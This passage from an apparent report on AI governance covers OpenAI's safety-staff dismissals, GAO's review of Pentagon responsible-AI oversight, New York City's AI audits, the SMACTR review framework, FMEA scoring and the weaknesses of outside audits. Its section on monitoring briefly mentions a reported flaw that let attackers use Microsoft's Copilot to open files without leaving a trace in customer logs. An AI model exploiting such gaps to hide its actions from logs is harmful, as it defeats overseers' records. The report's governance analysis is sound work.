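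Even if OpenAI had good grounds, the dismissals could make other safety staff more cautious about answering an evaluator's questions. The company could limit this effect by telling staff in writing what they may disclose and to whom, and by having someone outside management hear any appeal before a dismissal takes effect.

### The Pentagon

Government auditors can often get records that a private company would keep to itself. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the Department of Defense's responsible-AI work in *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-107837, 14 October 2026). According to the report, a central office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), issues guidance, and the armed services and defence agencies carry it out. The CDAO has a Responsible AI Division, and a working council is meant to bring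 everyone together.

The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI, according to GAO's account as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Officials from four services and agencies told GAO that they had run into problems in those months that collaboration would have helped with. The Air Force, for example, was building its own oversight structure and found it hard to learn what others were doing. The council has resumed meeting, but it still has no charter setting out its duties or how often it meets, and GAO warned that it "is at risk of lapsing again".

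The Responsible AI Division was also understaffed. In 2023 the department authorised ten posts, including one for an AI ethicist. By February 2026 the division had filled three, and officials did not expect it to hire more during a restructuring. At that point the department had counted 378 uses of AI, and officials thought the real number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI, 29 were still unfinished in April 2026.

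The CDAO has moved down the hierarchy. Until August 2025 it reported to the deputy secretary of defence, and it now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering. The department expects it both to speed up the use of AI and to oversee whether that use is responsible, which creates a conflict of interest much like that of a company's chief AI officer.

GAO surveyed ten services and agencies about one use of AI each, such as automatic target recognition. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four respondents said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets. Seven expected continuous monitoring of the system after deployment, and three did not know whether anyone would do it. Six said they had identified risks in operational use. The four who had identified none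 may be the greater worry, because finding risks is part of a reviewer's job.

GAO warned that answers from ten projects cannot represent the whole department, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Nine of the ten services and agencies had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to do so. The survey ran from June to August 2025, when the council had not met for months, but it cannot show that the lack of meetings caused the gaps.

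The tenets are weak as rules. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that they come from a memo, not a department instruction. In January 2026 a new strategy also changed the meaning of "responsible AI" at the Pentagon, which was now to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that month that the security risks "of moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

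GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the division's staffing needs. The department agreed, but as of 22 October it had done neither. Eight days is too short to prove anything, but by May 2026 the department had still not carried out GAO's older recommendations on AI collaboration and staffing. GAO therefore suggested that Congress consider ordering it to do so.

### New York City

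New York City's Office of Technology and Innovation also lacks control over the city agencies it is supposed to guide. In 2023 the state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, audited how the city governed its own use of AI and made three recommendations, including a unified framework for all agencies. His follow-up of 27 August 2026 found that the office had only partly carried out each one, according to Smart Cities Dive, a trade news site. The office had not yet finished its requirements for approving AI tools, its procedures for monitoring accuracy and bias, or its definition of acceptable use.

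City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that the city had made some progress. It had published preliminary guidance on generative AI, convened a steering committee and started to assess risks. But it relied on agencies to report their own tools, and it had no complete inventory and no formal way for the public to raise concerns. The risk assessments were also consultative or voluntary, and an office has little authority over the agencies most likely to need it if they can decline to consult it.

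The 2023 audit illustrates why self-reporting fails. The Department of Buildings told the auditors that it needed no AI policy because it did not use AI. Yet it allowed the inspectors in its facade safety programme to use AI to look for defects, and did not require them to report doing so, according to the local newspaper The Forum.

In reply to the follow-up, the city pointed out that its annual report in March had listed a record number of algorithmic tools. That helps with the inventory, but it does not show that the office has changed or refused any of the tools listed. The office also runs its own AI projects. A separate audit, the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation*, found that the chatbot built for the MyCity website appeared unable to give accurate or consistent information.

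The city is now creating an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which will analyse agencies' tools, evaluate their risks and set up a complaints process. The law required the office by June 2026. During the summer, City Hall told City & State that it had budgeted for six posts, but City Hall had announced nothing further about the office's work. When the six staff start work and which tool they change first will be worth watching.

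### Does spreading the work strengthen it?

Companies that break up or merge these groups often argue that the work gets stronger when it moves closer to the products. CTech, an Israeli business news site, reported that Brockman defended OpenAI's restructuring by saying it would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". This is a serious argument, because a specialist who sits with the engineers can fix a problem before it requires a report.

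Spreading responsible-AI specialists across product teams puts them under the person who wants to launch. It can also leave nobody responsible for comparing problems across products, and it makes cuts harder for outsiders to notice. Someone will probably notice if a central team shrinks from 30 people to seven, but 30 specialists spread across ten product teams can gradually move into ordinary engineering work without any announcement.

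The Pentagon and New York City show some of the problems that arise when the central group is weak. A Pentagon council stopped meeting, and officials in the armed services missed its help. New York City could not list the tools its agencies used. Both are mainly users of AI, so their experience may not apply to a laboratory where everyone works on a few large models. Their experience also isn't evidence against embedding specialists in separate teams with the support of a strong central group. The case for spreading the work is much weaker when doing so eliminates the central group.

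Comparing the same company before and after a reorganisation would give better evidence. Suppose a central group reviews 40 launches in a year and gets 12 of them changed. The company then moves the group's staff into product teams, where they review 40 launches the following year and get 3 changed. The company could say that its teams now fix problems earlier, and a critic could say that the specialists have lost their influence. To tell which is right, someone would have to count the changes that specialists obtained before the formal review and the serious problems that users or outsiders found after launch. Integration probably worked if early changes rose and problems found after launch fell, but the critic is probably right if early changes stayed flat and problems found after launch rose.

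Disagreements over launches reveal more than the number of incidents alone, which would be misleading because newer models can do more damage and a company that looks less carefully finds fewer problems. A board could ask how often embedded staff opposed a launch, whether they could take the matter to someone outside the product team, and how often they won. Companies could start recording these figures a year before they reorganise and let an outside evaluator check them afterwards.

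## Reviewing an AI system inside the organisation before release

A group with real authority still needs a routine for examining each system. The routine starts when someone enters the system in the organisation's inventory and continues for as long as the system runs. Before release, reviewers sort the system by risk, predict whom it may affect, gather its documents and test it. Their evidence goes to the launch review, where someone decides whether to release the system.

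### Inventory and sorting by risk

An inventory lists every AI system that an organisation builds, buys or uses, with its owner, purpose, version and planned release date. At the haulage company, the personnel department should add the ranking tool to the inventory as soon as it starts talking to vendors, because the company will have much less leverage to get test results from the vendor once it has signed a contract.

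The group then sorts the list by risk to find the systems that need a close look. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the company treats a system as a "Sensitive Use" if its foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. The ranking tool would qualify because it affects who gets a job, but a tool that drafts the company newsletter probably would not.

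### The SMACTR framework

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposed a procedure called SMACTR for the steps between sorting and launch. The letters stand for scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection, and an artifact is any document the work produces. A dedicated team of employees audits the system while colleagues are still building it. The procedure borrows heavily from aerospace, medicine and finance, where auditors expect a paper trail. Most of the researchers worked at Google, including Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell.

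| Stage | What the auditors do | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Establish what the system is for and which principles it must meet | Product requirements and a statement of principles (from the product team); an ethical review and a social impact assessment (from the auditors) |
| Mapping | Find out who is building the system and how its parts fit together | A map of the people involved, diagrams of the system, interview findings, a review of past documents, a first list of possible failures |
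| Artifact collection | Check that the product team has documented its work | A checklist (from the auditors); model cards and datasheets (from the product team) |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail | Test results and a chart ranking the ethical risks |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles | An updated risk analysis, a plan for fixing problems, a design history file and a summary report |

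Raji and colleagues illustrated the SMACTR framework with an imaginary consultancy and two imaginary clients. One client wants a smile detector to trigger the cameras in its photo booths, and the other wants a tool to screen reports of child abuse. The paper includes no trial on a real product, so it can't show that SMACTR catches more problems than a looser review. It also leaves open how an organisation should choose which systems to audit, so the organisation has to sort its systems before applying the framework.

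### Scoping and the impact assessment

During scoping, auditors ask whether the proposed use fits the organisation's principles and whom it might harm, but they hardly examine the system itself. The social impact assessment covers possible changes to people's health, property, rights and communities, and how the setting could make each harm worse. A smile detector that fails may annoy or exclude a customer, while a failure in child-abuse screening could leave a child in danger or break up a family.

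For the ranking tool, the assessment might list applicants with career breaks, disabled applicants with irregular work histories, and people who learned warehouse work abroad. It should also record that rejected applicants never see their scores and so cannot challenge them. A wrong rejection does more damage if the company is the largest employer in town. Each concern should lead to something a tester can check later.

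Assessors may not notice their own assumptions, so Raji and colleagues want independent experts and members of marginalised groups on the review board. They also suggest asking reviewers, after a first verdict, whether they might later regret it. The assessment should also cover foreseeable misuse. Microsoft's entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes guidance for teams on "unsupported uses", which include foreseeable uses that nobody designed or evaluated the system for. An example would be a depot manager using the ranking tool to choose whom to make redundant.

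### Mapping the decisions behind the system

During mapping, auditors interview the people building the system, because decisions that are reasonable on their own can cause harm when combined. Suppose the vendor, hoping to reduce staff turnover, trained the ranking tool to favour people who had stayed in their last job for at least a year, and the personnel department then set a high cut-off score to save recruiters time. Together, these choices could shut out most people who have worked on short contracts while raising children.

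Interviews also reveal what the measurements leave out. A vendor can make the tool reject fewer good applicants by letting it pass more weak ones. Which mistake matters more depends on what the company values, which an accuracy figure doesn't measure.

### Model cards and datasheets

A model card is a short document that accompanies a model and describes how the developers built it, what they intended it for, what data they used to evaluate it, and how well it performs for different groups of people. A datasheet is a similar document for a dataset. It explains how the dataset's creators collected the data, whether the data relates to people, and whether anyone reviewed the ethics of collecting it. The name comes from electronics, where a datasheet lists a component's operating characteristics and test results.

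In the photo-booth example, Raji and colleagues filled in a datasheet for CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. About 58% of the faces were labelled "female", which looks fairly balanced, but about 78% belonged to people aged 45 or under, so a detector trained on them might work badly for older customers. In the model card, the team also warned against treating a smile as proof that someone is happy.

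The haulage company should ask its vendor for both documents. A good datasheet would show that the training records cover only people employers had hired. Nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed, so the tool may have learned to copy past recruiters' choices. For the same reason, its accuracy on past hires is weak evidence of its accuracy on the applicants those recruiters rejected.

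The documents are often incomplete or missing. In the company that Jafari Meimandi and colleagues studied, the depth of the documents varied with a team's expertise and resources and with how risky the team thought its system was. The last factor is troubling because a team that underestimates a risk will also write less about it. Under SMACTR, auditors can write missing documents afterwards or make the product team do so. Such a document should carry the date it was actually written so that nobody mistakes it for evidence of early planning.

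### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for listing the ways a system could fail and deciding which to deal with first. According to the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), it originated in a 1949 US military procedure, and Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s. In SMACTR, auditors begin the FMEA during mapping, use it to guide the tests, and update it once they have the results.

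A team goes through a process step by step and writes down each possible failure, its cause and its effect. It then scores the failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. Multiplying the three scores gives a "risk priority number" between 1 and 1,000. Two rows of the haulage company's analysis might look like this, with invented scores:

| Failure | Cause | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Product |
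|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool ranks applicants with career breaks too low | Few past hires had gaps in their work history | 8 | 5 | 6 | 240 |
| The vendor's website shows applicants' medical forms to its other customers | An incorrect access setting | 9 | 2 | 3 | 54 |

The career-break failure is hard to detect because recruiters never read the applications at the bottom of the list, whereas another customer would probably report the medical forms within hours. Ranking the failures by their multiplied scores would have the company tackle career breaks first. That may well be the right choice, but the multiplication is a poor reason for it.

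However, the scores are only ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, point out that multiplying the scores is therefore mathematically unsound. Suppose the team decides that the two highest levels of severity are much worse than the rest, and renumbers level 9 as 80 and level 10 as 90. The ten levels keep the same order, so the new numbers are as legitimate as the old ones. But the product for the medical forms is now 80 × 2 × 3 = 480, twice the product for career breaks.

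The same change in a score also affects the product more in some rows than in others. On the original scale, one extra point of severity adds 30 to the product for career breaks (5 × 6) but only 6 for the medical forms (2 × 3).

Equal products can also represent very different dangers. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur as products, and some arise in 24 different ways. Quality Digest, a trade magazine, compares two manufacturing faults that both come to 240, the same as the career-break failure. The first scores 10 for severity, 8 for likelihood and 3 for difficulty of detection. Inspectors catch nearly every case, but one they miss can kill a customer. The second scores 3, 8 and 10 on the same scales, so most cases reach customers but cause minor annoyance at worst.

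Car makers have dealt with this partly by considering severity separately. Their older practice required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its product, so the haulage company would have to deal with the medical forms, which a simple cut-off on the product could let it ignore. In *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy*, for example, a clinical team followed up only failures with products of at least 100, to keep the number manageable. A newer car industry manual replaces the product with a table that gives most weight to severity, then likelihood, then detection.

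The scores used in the calculation are often unreliable too. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, from a UK radiotherapy centre, reports that staff first scored 34 possible failures independently. For half of the failures, the scores on at least one scale differed by more than five points. If one haulage reviewer gave the career-break failure a likelihood of 2 and another gave it 8, its product would be either 96 or 384. The radiotherapy staff agreed on final scores in a meeting. A review file should keep the individual scores as well as the agreed ones, since a wide gap suggests that the team is guessing.

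A team can also leave a failure off the list. Shebl and colleagues had two hospital teams analyse the use of two antibiotics, then compared their lists with 22 incidents that staff had reported over three years. Neither team had thought of omitted doses, the most commonly reported problem, which accounted for seven of the incidents. The sample is small and staff do not report everything, but the result is a good reason to check records as well as asking colleagues what they remember. The haulage company could start with applicants' complaints.

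There is little evidence on how well FMEA works for the social and ethical risks of AI. In 2020 Raji and colleagues knew of no one who had used it to examine such risks in a large AI product. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) found no earlier study of machine-learning practitioners' views on using it this way. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) applied only parts of the method to the development of image generators. The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* warns that FMEA works upwards from individual failures and can miss those that arise from a whole system, such as the combination of training data and cut-off score that shut out people on short contracts.

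Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is most useful for getting people from different departments to write down what could go wrong. The company should deal with the most severe failures separately, and use the multiplied risk scores only as a rough guide to the order in which it tests the rest.

### Testing, launch and monitoring

Testers could give the ranking tool pairs of applications that differ only in a career break, and compare the ranks. They could also run last year's applications through it and compare how women and men fare, a calculation that hiring law in some places requires. SMACTR adds adversarial testing, in which testers look for unusual inputs that make the system fail badly. For the ranking tool, these might include a foreign qualification or a CV in an odd format.

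Reviewers need to agree on a passing threshold before they see any results, because one chosen afterwards will tend to fall just below the tool's score. Raji and colleagues don't give a number for how close different groups' results must be, so someone has to choose one for each system. Microsoft's marketing organisation runs automated checks on a customer-service agent and halts deployment if the agent misses its quality bars, which leaves people less room to change their minds after seeing the results.

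During reflection, the auditors compare the results with the principles and work out remedies with the engineers. Raji and colleagues imagine the photo-booth project going ahead once the engineers retrain the detector on more varied faces and make the automatic trigger optional. They think the company might stall or cancel the child-abuse screening tool. The haulage company could sensibly allow a three-month trial at one depot, with recruiters reading a random sample of the applications the tool ranks lowest.

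The signed decision should name the version of the tool, the person who approved it and any conditions. It belongs in the design history file, an idea Raji and colleagues took from makers of medical devices. US law requires those companies to record how they designed and tested each device, and they add new risks to the record as they discover them. An AI developer's file should let someone unfamiliar with the project reconstruct the main decisions.

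After release, the company should check how often recruiters overrule the ranking, and review the tool again if the vendor updates it or the personnel department moves the cut-off. These checks depend on good records. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Microsoft's Copilot assistant to open files without leaving a trace in the log that customers rely on. Microsoft could check whether this had happened only because it had a second set of logs. It searched more than 90 million entries and found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

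### Microsoft's reviews and what its figures leave out

Microsoft wrote its first Responsible AI Standard, the internal rulebook for its AI work, in 2019 and has recently rebuilt it. Some requirements now apply to every model, platform or application, and others only in particular circumstances, such as when a system can act on a user's behalf. A new chapter covers applications from other companies. It requires staff to study the developer's documents, assess the risks of their own intended use, and record any remaining risk and their reasons for going ahead. Much of this would suit the haulage company, which also uses a tool it did not build.

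Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, an undated article about the company's IT department, describes the review from an engineer's point of view. The engineering team registers a project in an internal online tool during the design phase and names the "champion" who should review it. Before release, the team must document the data the system will use, the harms it might cause and what the team has done about them. Specialists in responsible AI, security and privacy join the review if the project is sensitive or uses generative AI.

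Microsoft has also changed how it sorts projects. Employees answer a few factual questions, and software directs them to the requirements that fit their answers. The company says it has added quality checks, which are necessary because one wrong answer could leave a risky system with too few requirements.

From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft handled nearly 2,500 generative AI cases and more than 450 Sensitive Uses. Those Sensitive Uses were roughly a quarter of the more than 1,900 since 2019. Over 30% of them involved AI agents or similar tools that act with some autonomy, and nearly 30% were systems Microsoft was building for particular customers.

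These figures show that the reviewers handle many cases, but not how many releases they refused, delayed or changed, or how often they decided that a team had understated its risks. Microsoft's report describes the 2,500 cases on different pages as reviews, releases and submissions for guidance, so it is also unclear what the company counted. The total averages about ten cases per working day, so many probably got only a brief look.

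The report's case studies are more informative because they describe changes to products. While testing an image generator, staff found that a request for "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce pictures of children, even though the user had not mentioned them. They made the safety filter stricter and accepted that it would block some harmless images. Reviewers of Copilot Health worried that users would leave out important facts, such as a recent long flight when asking about calf pain, so the product team designed the service to ask follow-up questions. But Microsoft chose which cases to describe, and the three it covers at greatest length all ended in a release.

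### Signs of a bad review in the file

Companies rarely publish their review files, so it is hard to know how often reviews are done badly. A director or auditor who obtains a file can look for several signs of a bad review.

A late start is the easiest problem to spot. The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* notes that developers often find ethical defects only during testing late in development, when fixing them is expensive and causes delays. In the haulage company's file, the impact assessment might be dated three weeks after the contract with the vendor. The proposed remedies would also look suspiciously minor, such as a warning on the recruiters' screen or an hour of training, because by then nobody could change the tool or choose another one.

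A team that plays down its own risks is harder to detect, because each of its answers may be true. The personnel department could write that the tool has no serious effect on applicants because recruiters make the final decision. Yet recruiters read only the top of the list, so the tool decides the outcome for everyone below the cut-off. The file would contain no interview with anyone outside the department, and its description of the tool might closely match the vendor's brochure. The responsible-AI group could check for this by having someone else answer the sorting questions for a random sample of systems classed as low-risk.

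Sometimes the people in charge prevent a review. In the hospital study *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, staff proposed 19 subjects for analysis in six months and completed eight. Lack of time stopped seven of the others, and in three cases the person responsible thought the analysis unnecessary. The decision always belonged to whoever ran the unit or process. An auditor who finds an inventory entry with no review attached should ask who decided to skip it.

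Checklists are easy to complete after the release decision has been made. Raji and colleagues recommend asking engineers to describe how they assessed a risk, since people can tick "yes" without thinking. A form's edit history is often more useful than the form itself. It might show that one person ticked forty boxes in ten minutes on the afternoon after the launch meeting, or that the same paragraph about fairness appears in the files for a ranking tool and a chatbot. A "yes" beside "bias testing complete" means little if the test report is dated a week later.

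Unrecorded exceptions are the hardest to find. Suppose the group asked for a lower cut-off, and the head of personnel got a director to waive the request over the phone. The file would contain the request and the launch, but no reply. An auditor can look for such gaps by comparing every condition in the file with the settings of the tool in use. The version number is also worth checking, since the company may have reviewed version 2 and released version 3. A proper exception needs a name, a written reason and an expiry date, after which someone has to decide again.

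## Commissioning an outside audit and choosing the auditor

Even a careful internal review produces a record written by the company's own staff. An outside audit can check both that record and the system itself. For the audit to be useful, the company has to ask a question that an auditor can answer, and hire one independent enough to report unwelcome findings.

### Turning a worry into an audit question

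Suppose a recruiter at the haulage company says the ranking tool seems to rank people lower if they took time off to raise children. The question "Is the tool fair?" is too vague for an audit contract, because two honest auditors could test different things and reach opposite conclusions. The company should settle five points before it approaches an auditor.

| Point | Too vague | Precise enough to audit |
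|---|---|---|
| Target | The hiring software | Version 3 of the ranking tool, with the cut-off score in use at all four depots |
| Criterion | It treats people fairly | Adding a one-year career break to an otherwise identical application lowers its rank by no more than five places in a hundred |
| Affected groups | Everyone who applies | Applicants with a gap of a year or more, with separate results for women and men |
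| Period | Recently | 1 January to 30 June |
| Confidence | The auditor is satisfied | Strong enough to justify ending the vendor's contract, so the auditor runs the tests |

The period the audit covers matters because settings change. If the personnel department lowered the cut-off in April, an audit of January to June covers two different settings. The auditor should report the results for each separately, since a combined figure could hide poor results under one of them.

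The company should name the groups it wants audited because auditors tend to look at the same few. In the survey for *Who Audits the Auditors?*, age, race or ethnicity, and sex were the only protected categories that more than half of the auditors said they considered. A company worried about how the system treats disabled applicants has to write them into the contract. An auditor can conclude less from real applications when a group is small. If only 40 people with career breaks applied, one decision changes their success rate by 2.5 percentage points, so the auditor will need invented test applications as well.

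Accountants distinguish between two levels of assurance. To give reasonable assurance, they do enough work to state a positive conclusion, such as that the accounts are accurate. To give limited assurance, they do less work and state only that they found nothing to suggest otherwise. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar four-step scale for the companies that build the most capable models. Limited assurance may be enough for a tool that drafts the newsletter, but the haulage company may need more for its hiring, which it may have to defend before a tribunal.

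The company also needs to decide what the audit is for. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, by Goodman and Trehu, distinguishes checking that a system complies with a law or standard from assuring people that it works as its maker claims. The distinction matters because a tool can work as claimed and still break employment law.

### Auditing governance, a model or an application

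A governance audit examines who is responsible for an organisation's AI, what the rules are and whether staff follow them. One audit can cover dozens of tools and can reveal that nobody has the power to withdraw a bad one, but it does not measure how any tool affects applicants.

An audit of a model tests only the software, so it suits the vendor, who can correct a fault for every customer at once. An audit of the deployed application also covers the tool's settings and the people who use it. This second kind of audit examines the tool where it can cause harm, but the result applies only to one company's way of working, so the vendor cannot reuse it as evidence about other customers.

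*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* uses a hypothetical hiring tool to show how much it can matter whether an audit covers the model alone or the application that uses it. The tool displays candidates in pages, and recruiters mostly contact the people on the first page. If each page holds ten names, a candidate who falls from tenth place to eleventh can miss out on an interview, even though the drop looks trivial in a test of the model.

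Auditors may also need a company's internal records to explain what they find. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, imagine an insurer whose software charges more in certain parts of town. An auditor could detect the difference by comparing quotes, but would need the insurer's records to discover that the model had learned from old data, collected when many young drivers lived in those areas and had more accidents.

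Brundage and colleagues want audits of the leading AI developers to cover the whole organisation, because a model can do harm inside the company even if it is never sold. A company that buys one hiring tool has a simpler problem and should start by auditing the application, where applicants encounter the tool. If the results are bad, it should then examine the vendor's model. A governance audit is a sensible addition once the company has too many tools to test individually.

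### The criterion audit

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, by Khoa Lam and colleagues, proposes a procedure called the criterion audit. An independent outsider decides whether a system meets a public list of requirements, which come from a law or a standard. Each requirement must describe something the auditor can observe or verify, and the system complies only if it meets all of them. The procedure has five steps:

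1. The auditor interviews staff or sends them a questionnaire to learn what the system does.
2. The company submits documents for each criterion, and the auditor forms a preliminary opinion.
3. The auditor checks that the evidence is genuine, for example by reading message logs or watching staff repeat a calculation.
4. The auditor publishes a report with the result for each criterion, the overall outcome and a formal opinion.
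5. A certificate records whether the system passed or failed.

Lam and colleagues use the term "indirect verification" for audits in which the company tests the system and the auditor judges whether the testing was good enough. They prefer this to direct assessment, in which the auditor tests the system, partly because it costs less when a company has many tools. They also argue that auditors who run their own tests may not be independent enough to judge those tests.

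The drawback is that the company can choose flattering data or measures before the auditor arrives. Lam and colleagues accept that direct assessment may protect better against rubber-stamping, and allow auditors to combine the two approaches. The haulage company could submit documents for most criteria and have the auditor run the career-break test independently.

The researchers have used the method to audit hiring tools under New York City's law. The only analysis the law explicitly requires is a comparison of how different groups fare, but they added criteria for governance and risk assessment. For example, the company must show that whoever is accountable for bias can influence changes to the product, which would expose a responsible-AI group that lacks that influence.

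All the researchers work for BABL AI, a business that sells these audits. Their paper explains the method but does not test whether tools that pass treat applicants any better. They also admit that there is no settled meaning of a pass. Financial auditors choose among four types of opinion with agreed definitions. One of these, a "disclaimer", means the auditor is giving no opinion and must explain why. AI auditors have no widely accepted equivalent, so the contract should state what each outcome means.

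### What the ISO and NIST documents certify

When asked about an audit, vendors often point to a well-known standard. ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 standard that Simon Jarvers's start-up had met, covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, roles, risk assessments and procedures for improvement. A certificate comes from a governance audit, so it does not show that any particular tool is accurate, fair or lawful.

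ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, such as the competence of their staff. This makes their certificates more trustworthy.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued the AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 as voluntary guidance. It groups the work of managing AI risk under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST does not certify anyone against the framework, so a vendor that claims to be "NIST-compliant" has usually assessed itself. An auditor can draw criteria from the framework but has to turn its general advice into specific requirements that can be tested.

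When the ranking tool's vendor presents an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the haulage company should ask which parts of the vendor's business it covers and who accredited the certifier. The certificate is a reason to expect orderly records, but the company still needs test results for the tool.

### How an audit can comply and still test too little

Even a standard written for one kind of software can leave large gaps. The forensic laboratories that Jin and colleagues studied use STRmix, a program that compares DNA from a crime scene with a suspect's. It calculates how much more likely the DNA evidence would be if the suspect had contributed to the sample than if someone else had. Before running it, an analyst must estimate how many people's DNA is in the sample.

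Analysts often misjudge how many people's DNA is in a sample. In one of New York's two reports, they underestimated the number for 25 of 40 five-person samples, and the software then missed some people whose DNA was present. Yet laboratories in Florida and Maryland tested the program's accuracy with the true number, which no analyst knows in a real case. The standard, ASB 018, allows this because it lists accuracy and user input as separate items. A laboratory can measure accuracy with perfect inputs, then change the inputs in another experiment without measuring accuracy again.

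The standard also defines validation as a check against "predetermined specifications" but never requires a laboratory to write any. Maryland's report gave false negative rates of up to 16% and concluded that the software had performed as expected. Since the laboratory had not set a limit beforehand, no result could have counted as a failure. ASB 018 also calls for "sufficient" studies without defining the word. To check whether repeated runs gave consistent answers, Maryland used one sample with four contributors, while New York used eight with two to five.

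In some reports, laboratories relied on people to catch the software's mistakes. One laboratory wrote that a trained analyst would notice and correct certain odd results, but it had not tested whether analysts do. A hiring vendor makes a similar untested claim when it promises that recruiters will spot a bad ranking.

Jin and colleagues read the standard as permissively as they could to find out what it allows. Only one of the five reports claims to comply, and three predate the 2020 standard. Two of the researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving such software. The five reports show that a laboratory could satisfy the standard's wording without changing what it already did, but at least 91 US laboratories use STRmix, so the sample is too small to establish how common weak audits are.

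Auditors disagree about how precisely regulation should define an audit. In the survey for *Who Audits the Auditors?*, 47% of respondents wanted regulation to define what an audit entails, while 53% preferred standards and guidelines without a fixed definition. Cathy O'Neil, who runs the auditing firm ORCAA, feared that a legal definition would be too narrow, while Liz O'Sullivan of Parity, another auditing firm, feared that disingenuous businesses would rush into the field without one.

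Jin and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a standard requires the laboratory to set a pass mark in advance but lets it choose the number. The standard should also state who does each task and the least they must do. The haulage company can follow this advice by writing in its contract, "The auditor will run 500 pairs of applications, and the tool fails if a career break lowers an applicant's rank by more than five places in a hundred in over 25 of them." This leaves much less room for a convenient result than "The auditor will consider career breaks", which would permit almost anything.

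### When the client picks and pays

A precise contract does not help much if the auditor is afraid to report a failure. The company under audit usually chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm again. Even an honest auditor can feel pressure to accept the client's plausible explanation for a doubtful case, especially when the case arises late in the project and next year's contract is under discussion.

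A client can also look for an auditor who is likely to give a favourable verdict, which accountants call opinion shopping. Lam and colleagues write that almost nothing stops AI auditors from making their audits as easy to pass as possible. An auditing firm with stricter independence rules than the law requires risks losing clients to one without them. Auditors do have this incentive to be lenient, although BABL AI has an interest in complaining about it because it competes with the less strict firms.

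*Who Audits the Auditors?* gives the broadest picture of algorithmic auditing, although it dates from 2022. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini listed 438 people and 189 organisations involved in algorithmic audits or closely related work. They interviewed industry leaders in ten sessions and received 152 responses to an anonymous survey. Only 56 respondents had taken part in an audit, and most responses came from the United States, so the survey's percentages are rough.

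The auditors had little power over their clients. Of the 43 who answered a question about unmet needs, 28 lacked a commitment from the client to fix problems within a set time, and 23 could not require changes before the system went into use. About 80% of auditors had recommended changes that the client did not make. Only 7% used a standardised framework and set of tools, which makes it hard for a buyer to compare one firm's work with another's.

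Outsiders could rarely check the auditors' work. When the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, seven provided some documentation and four linked to results. Several blamed confidentiality agreements with clients. Auditors ranked cost and clients' reluctance to be audited as the biggest barriers to their work. Some companies believe they are safer in court if they don't know whether their systems discriminate.

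### Audit-washing

Under these conditions, an audit can do more harm than no audit. Goodman and Trehu argue that a poor audit is at best meaningless and at worst gives a company an excuse for the harm the audit was supposed to prevent. They compare audit-washing to greenwashing, in which trivial steps earn a company a reputation for protecting the environment.

For example, when the US Federal Trade Commission settles a case with a company, it often requires an outside assessment of the company's privacy programme, which measures the company against its own goals. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although during the same period courts had ruled against some of its services, including in cases that suggested it had broken wiretapping laws. The assessor may have been right that Google met the criterion, but the criterion was too easy.

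Facebook's civil rights audit failed instead because the company had not committed itself to acting on the findings. In 2018, under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, Facebook commissioned a review led by Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union. The final report, published in 2020, described some of the company's decisions about posts by President Trump as "significant setbacks for civil rights". Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, replied that it would not make every change the auditors wanted.

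Facebook paid its auditors and they still criticised it, so paid auditors are not always lenient. These auditors were also well known, and a whitewash would have damaged their reputations. A small firm auditing an obscure hiring tool would risk less by writing a lenient report, and angering the client could hurt it more.

### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996 the state has required certain highly polluting plants to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator.

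The rules already included several safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years and could decertify auditors who filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, though a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

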